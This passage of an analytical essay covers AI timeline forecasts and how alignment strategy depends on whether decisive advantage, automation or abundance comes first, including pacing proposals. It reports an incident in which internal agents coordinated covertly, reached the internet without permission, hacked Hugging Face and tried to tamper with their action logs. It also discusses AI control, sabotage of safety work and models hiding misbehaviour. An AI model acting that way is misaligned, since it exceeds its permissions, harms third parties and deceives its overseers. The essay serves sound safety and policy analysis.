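In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September.

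Cotra also underestimated AI capabilities. In January 2026, she predicted that by December AI would succeed half the time at software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By early March, METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours, though the uncertainty ran from about 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

AI 2027 erred in the other direction, predicting faster progress than occurred. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which a later update raised to about 75%. The group had already lengthened its timelines by several years in December 2025, then began shortening them again within months. So even forecasters who were right to expect rapid progress have been poor at judging its exact speed.

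This record is a modest reason to think the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 are too late. It isn't a stronger one because anyone who always expects fast progress will look accurate over 18 months of unusually fast progress.

It is much less informative about economic effects. Superforecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue, expecting OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had passed that by July. But the quick job losses that some people expected haven't followed, and forecasts about a robot-built economy can't be tested yet.

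Someone who trusts the bullish forecasters on research and Lee on robots would therefore expect a much longer gap than either side's forecasts suggest, perhaps decades in which AI far surpasses people at intellectual work while people still do most of the physical work. Such a gap would leave more time for someone to turn a lead in AI into a decisive advantage before abundance arrived, but also more time for rivals to catch up.

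## What should alignment work do under each order?

People who work on AI safety have to choose their projects before they know which event will come first. In December 2025, Forethought argued that the likely order should affect their choice. A plan that depends on a new law, for example, is worth little if somebody could gain a decisive advantage before legislators vote on it.

In one of the three paths Forethought describes, a silent intelligence explosion, AI changes the world only modestly until a breakthrough leads quickly to superintelligence. Governments at that point are much as they are today, so Forethought would prepare to automate safety research and perhaps to slow development at the critical moment. It would leave most other problems until superintelligent AI could help with them.

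In a turbocharged economy, AI drives growth in many industries, and large numbers of people lose their jobs before an intelligence explosion begins. People learn by trial and error how to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. Forethought's *Which type of transformative AI will come first?*, a newsletter version of the same essay, adds that plans that need strong political will become more realistic on this path. Forethought would also prepare for the possibility that governments can't keep up with private companies.

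On the path Forethought calls "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and reach agreements. Good tools could help rival governments see the same dangers and agree on what to do, while bad ones could mislead millions of people. This change could come before a decisive advantage, mass automation or abundance, so it doesn't imply any order among them.

Forethought thinks the silent path gets too much attention, partly because it is easier to picture than a world that AI has already changed in many ways. One argument for concentrating on it is that few other people would be preparing for it. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to an early decisive advantage and a 60% chance to early automation. A project aimed at the first case is the better choice if it would do three times as much good there as a project aimed at early automation would do in the second, since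 0.3 × 3 is 0.9 and 0.6 × 1 is 0.6. Forethought accepts that the silent path is neglected but finds many of the proposals for it underwhelming, so it doubts that work on it does three times as much good.

Since then, AI research has sped up while total employment has hardly changed, which fits the silent path. But the speed-up hasn't been very silent. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI development.

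### If a decisive advantage comes first

There might be only a year or two of warning before a decisive advantage. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to make human AI researchers obsolete in 2027, and *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. Both dates leave little time to pass laws or train new researchers, though neither is a forecast of when a decisive advantage would arrive.

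The public might get even less warning, because a company can use its best models for research without selling them. AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders know this only because Anthropic chose to publish it. Chan and colleagues find that current reporting laws either don't properly cover such internal use or don't specify what companies must report.

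Safety tests just before a model's public release could therefore come too late. OpenAI disclosed an incident in July in which about 1,200 of its internal agents were supposed to complete hacking tests separately. Instead, they coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

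Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring companies to have powerful models independently tested before using them internally, and to run some systems on networks with no outside connection. Security against theft also matters, because a spy who steals a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can run the model without the company's monitoring and reduces the company's lead.

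Only a few executives, researchers and officials would make the important decisions. Alignment in the narrow sense of making AI follow its owner's intentions would not stop them from seizing power, and might help them. Alignment work under this order therefore has to include checks on people as well as on AI. Chan and colleagues propose requiring AI systems to obey the law, and buying AI tools that help the branches of government check one another. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials willing to carry them out. If AI replaced those people, an AI that refused illegal orders would keep that obstacle in place.

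Slow projects lose most of their value in this order. Jurkovic argues that most people in AI safety who aren't technical researchers are pursuing plans that are unlikely to produce results within 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic would have them press AI companies to slow down sharply, lobby California's government, or prepare to lobby Washington if there is an incident about ten times as severe as the one at Hugging Face. This is good advice if the forecast is right. If superintelligence takes ten years, dropping every slower project would turn out to be a mistake, so it makes more sense for only some people to switch.

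### Using AI to make AI safe

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to give AI a growing role in making later AI safe. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Ajeya Cotra says that once AI can do most AI research, she would like companies to move as much of its labour as possible from building better AI to protecting people from AI. The AI could work on alignment, find and fix security holes in software, develop defences against new diseases and help governments negotiate.

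This requires a period in which AI is already very useful for safety research but not yet too powerful to control. Cotra thinks the period would have to last at least six months to a year without any drastic slowdown, and people would have to notice that it had begun. If AI became superintelligent within days of reaching some threshold, nobody would have time to redirect anything.

The abilities might also arrive in an unlucky order. AI could become very good at improving the training of other AI before it was much use for anything else, or learn to design viruses before it could help to stop them. Cotra is somewhat reassured that much safety research resembles ordinary AI research. She says her friends in safety research already get far more help from AI than she does with grant decisions. AI may be much less helpful with moral philosophy or negotiation, where it is harder to tell quickly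 whether an answer is good.

A hostile AI could sabotage alignment work. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that this makes alignment the worst job to give it. Cotra replied that such an AI would have similar reasons to do other jobs badly. It might do bad work on disease defences because it might later want to threaten people with a disease, or on tools that help people think clearly because they might then discover that it was hostile. Part of the answer is what researchers call control, which means getting useful work from an AI while assuming it might be untrustworthy. Cotra is fairly optimistic that control will work on early systems.

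But if checking a piece of research takes people a tenth as long as doing it used to, AI can make the research at most ten times as fast, however quickly it works. If people stop checking, they have to trust the AI before they know that it is trustworthy. Chan and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI systems found better solutions than human experts to a safety research problem, but they say that nobody has solved the problem of reliably using AI to oversee AI.

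Cotra thinks the plan is most likely to fail because companies never carry it out. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign only 100 of them to safety. That could be more safety research than the company did before, but still far too little to keep up with everything else. None of the companies has said what share of its AI labour it would redirect, and each would be under great pressure to stay ahead.

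A law could require companies to use half their computing power for safety work, but inspectors would have to decide what counts. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer in some ways, but also makes it a better product. Cotra thinks governments currently lack regulators with enough technical knowledge to enforce such a rule. An agreement among the companies might break competition law. She would like companies to steadily increase the share of computing power they use for safety from now on, because large organisations are bad at changing direction suddenly.

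Researchers outside the companies may also be unable to buy access to the best models by then. A company that is far enough ahead might keep its best system to itself. Even if it sells access, the price could be very high, because the company could use the same chips to improve its AI. Cotra suggests that a foundation could buy its own chips, rent them out in normal times and use them for safety work when the acceleration begins. The foundation would still have to persuade a company to let it run the latest model on them.

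The plan is compatible with slowing down, because people would use much of the extra time to have AI do safety research. Cotra would rather the world took 10 or 20 years than one year to go from automated AI research to vastly superhuman AI, and she would prefer small steps to a long pause followed by a jump. Lifland (2026) is more pessimistic in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He doesn't think anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI's help, and he thinks getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown.

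### If automation comes first

Voters would notice if machines took over most jobs before anyone could dominate the world. There would probably be years of warning, and courts, unions and legislatures would help decide what to do. Companies would have deployed millions of AI agents by then, so researchers would have many more failures to study, most of them in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe.

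Those failures would be useful but incomplete evidence. An AI that behaves well while people can easily switch it off might behave differently once they can't. Training a model not to misbehave can also teach it to hide its misbehaviour, so fewer incidents might mean either that methods had improved or that models had become better at avoiding detection. It would still be important to test whether a model's good behaviour is genuine, but researchers would have more time to do it.

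People could also lose control without any AI trying to seize it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people. Firms need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI fills those roles, strikes lose their force, and governments have less to fear from unhappy citizens. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to one that doesn't, so handing control to AI can make sense for each organization even as people as a whole lose influence.

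These losses can reinforce one another. Firms that depend on AI could lobby for laws that favour it, and those laws could make human workers even less competitive. A reader of Forethought's newsletter describes a similar danger in which AI agents negotiate and trade mainly with one another. People might then get no benefit from most of the economy and be unable to supervise it.

People who lose their work may not lose their influence. Retired people do little paid work, but politicians court them because they vote and own property. However, their votes and property depend on laws that working people enforce. If AI systems did most of the work of courts, police forces and armies, people's rights would depend much more on how those systems were set up and whether anyone could change them.

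Aligning each AI with its owner wouldn't solve this problem. A company's AI could faithfully pursue profit, and a ministry's AI could carry out its minister's orders, while most people steadily lost influence. Work on AI law, ownership and democratic oversight would become more valuable, as would ways of measuring how much influence people still have over important institutions. Forethought would also develop legal and technical frameworks for AI agents with roughly human-level ability, so that clear rules exist before firms and governments depend on these agents.

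Unrest could make all of this harder. Forethought warns that the same path could bring a growing class of unemployed people, secretive decisions by small elites and wars over new technologies. Political attention might produce good safety laws, but angry voters could just as easily want to tax robots or punish foreign competitors, neither of which would make AI more trustworthy. Safety researchers would therefore benefit from having specific proposals ready before public attention peaks.

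### If abundance comes first

Alignment work would be easiest if abundance came first. Governments could pay for decades of research, keep human backups for important systems and support everyone whose job disappeared. Researchers might best spend their time on long theoretical projects that would be useless in a two-year emergency.

Planning for abundance to come first has two problems. Full abundance would probably need robots to do much of the world's physical work, so it is unlikely to come early. Wealth might also do little to reduce competition between states, since governments compete for security as well as comfort, and a rich country that fears its rival can spend more on AI than a poor one.

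Partial abundance, such as faster medical research without cheap housing, is more realistic and could weaken one argument for haste. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later. If existing systems were already speeding up the search for cures, delaying more dangerous ones would harm patients less. But early cures could also make people more eager for the next generation of AI, and they wouldn't remove the fear that a rival might build it first.

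There isn't much reason to specialise in this order now, because if it happens, people will have plenty of time and money to prepare for whatever comes next.

### If the events come close together

Plans that use one event to prepare for another would fail if all three came within a year or so. Nobody could wait for the new wealth to pay displaced workers, or spend a decade learning from AI agents' mistakes before trusting them with research. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in.

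For example, an unemployment benefit could rise automatically when joblessness passed a certain level. Officials and data-centre operators could agree in advance on how to pause particular AI research projects. Chan and colleagues also recommend emergency plans for job losses, international crises and loss of control, as well as war games that simulate an intelligence explosion.

Choosing the evidence that should trigger such measures is difficult. Estimates of how much Anthropic has sped up, for example, vary widely with the method. A government that had promised to stop all AI research once the pace of progress doubled would struggle to tell whether it had. It could accept weak evidence for less disruptive steps, such as more frequent inspections, and require stronger evidence for a pause.

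Organisations can also be slow to act. Cotra said a grant at the foundation where she then worked could pass through two to four layers of staff before approval, and that spending a billion dollars quickly on AI labour might need a different process. Wiblin thought he might dither for a long time in the foundation's place, afraid of spending billions on a false alarm. Agreeing in advance on who can make the decision would save time, whatever the trigger.

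### Work that is useful in any order

Better information about AI companies would help whichever comes first. Cotra wants companies to publish their best internal test scores every three months, whether or not they are releasing a product. She would like to know what share of code changes AI both wrote and reviewed with little human involvement, since this shows how much authority people have handed over. She also wants companies to report their worst safety incidents, such as a model lying about something important and covering it up.

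Companies might prefer to give this information only to a government agency. Cotra thinks publishing it is better, because a small agency might interpret it too slowly or raise the alarm and not be believed. She compares this with Joe Biden's debate performance in 2024. Everyone saw it at once, and the public argument that followed led him to leave the race. A private warning from a few experts would probably not have had that effect.

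Defences that take a long time to build are another good investment. AI might soon speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one at a time. Stockpiles of masks and medicines would be useful in a fast or slow takeoff, and in a pandemic that had nothing to do with AI. The same applies to repairing the software that runs power grids and hospitals.

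Methods for checking whether a country or company is keeping an agreement on AI would also help, because rivals won't slow down if they can't tell whether others are cheating. Chan and colleagues point out that the powers needed for these checks could be abused. For example, a government could use badly written rules to slow every company except its favourite. That would make a decisive advantage more likely, so the public and the courts need to be able to see how officials use these powers.

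### Can people change the order?

Forethought thinks the order may be quite flexible, and considers the silent path unusually dangerous. If that path is likely but not inevitable, people could try to avoid it by speeding up other uses of AI. The most promising are tools that help people coordinate, judge evidence or automate safety research. These tools might not take decades to spread, as electricity did. For example, an email service can add a spam filter for all its users at once, and most people benefit from satellite data through weather forecasts without handling the data themselves.

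Speeding up mass automation or abundance enough to change the order would be much harder. Both need new buildings, robots and habits, and AI research has a head start. Changing the order would probably take years of delay in AI research as well as faster adoption everywhere else.

Views on whether to slow AI down depend heavily on what people expect to happen without intervention. Cotra notes that those who want to speed AI up often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread, and would like to cut that to 35. People who fear a catastrophe may expect the whole change to happen in one year, and would like to stretch it to ten.

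Government review could affect the order in either direction, depending on when it happens. If officials review models only before public release, customers have to wait, but the company can keep using its new model for research. That would slow mass automation and bring a decisive advantage relatively closer. Reviewing models before internal use would avoid this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants the government to be able to block both public release and internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.

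Export controls on chips could hold back China and give American companies room to slow down without losing their lead. But if the companies don't slow down, the controls only lengthen that lead, and a decisive advantage requires a long one. In RAND's simulations, acting early usually worked better than acting forcefully later, which is a reason to settle, before the lead grows, how the leader will use its extra time.

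### Anthropic's six weeks

In late November, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay was the first real test of how much a company might slow down by choice. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main reasons were to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay.

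Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei proposes a law that would require 60 to 90 days at first and let a qualified agency extend the period.

These measures would have small effects, according to the AI Futures Project's model. Lifland estimates that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so Anthropic can start training in January with better methods than it had in November. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) separately estimates the effects of the waiting periods with the same model.

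| Length of wait | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The waits have such small effects because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose a new model makes research 20% faster. In a 14-day wait, the company does work that would have taken about 11.7 days with the new model, so it loses 2.3 days. If the new model doubles the speed of research, the company loses seven days. The same wait delays research more as AI becomes more important to it, but each wait never causes a delay longer than the wait itself.

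Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that even a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach an extremely dangerous level. A 14-day wait for each generation would then add up to 12 weeks at most.

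Neither measure would put mass automation ahead of automated AI research. By Lifland's estimates, the longer wait would delay AI that can do office work by more than it delays automated research, widening the gap between them by roughly 1.5 to 3 months. The wider gap could be useful, because Cotra hopes AI can work on safety during that period. Developers could in principle release a new model to customers while still waiting to use it for research, which would help the automation of ordinary work catch up a little. But Anthropic has also paused some model launches, which has the opposite effect.

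Outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic has given up. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick. A third pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could matter more than the delay. Independent evaluators with access like an employee's, which Anthropic has begun to allow, would be better able to judge.

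### Rivals and revenue

If only one company waits, another can take its place. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He would rather slow down while keeping export controls and seeking cooperation with China on safety.

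His figures allow a slowdown of a few months if all the American companies take part, which is far short of the many years Lifland thinks are necessary. Lifland therefore wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

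*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that an American slowdown would also slow China to some extent. Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and fewer new methods to steal. It is unclear how much of China's progress depends on American research. If most of it does, the United States can slow down a good deal before it loses its lead.

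A company's choices also affect how fast its rivals move. Amodei hopes that Anthropic's safety practices will push other companies to adopt similar ones, and says this works best when Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that racing for the lead also makes others race, and that the trade isn't worth making if even Anthropic's safety standards are far too low.

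Speeding up useful applications has a similar drawback, because the model that tutors a child can usually also write code for AI research, and the money from tutoring pays for more chips. A general subsidy for using AI could therefore bring automated research closer, even if its supporters only wanted better schools. Paying for work that AI companies would otherwise neglect, such as fixing old public software or building tools to verify agreements, carries less of this risk. Much of that work could also use cheaper or older models, which would send less money to the leading AI companies.
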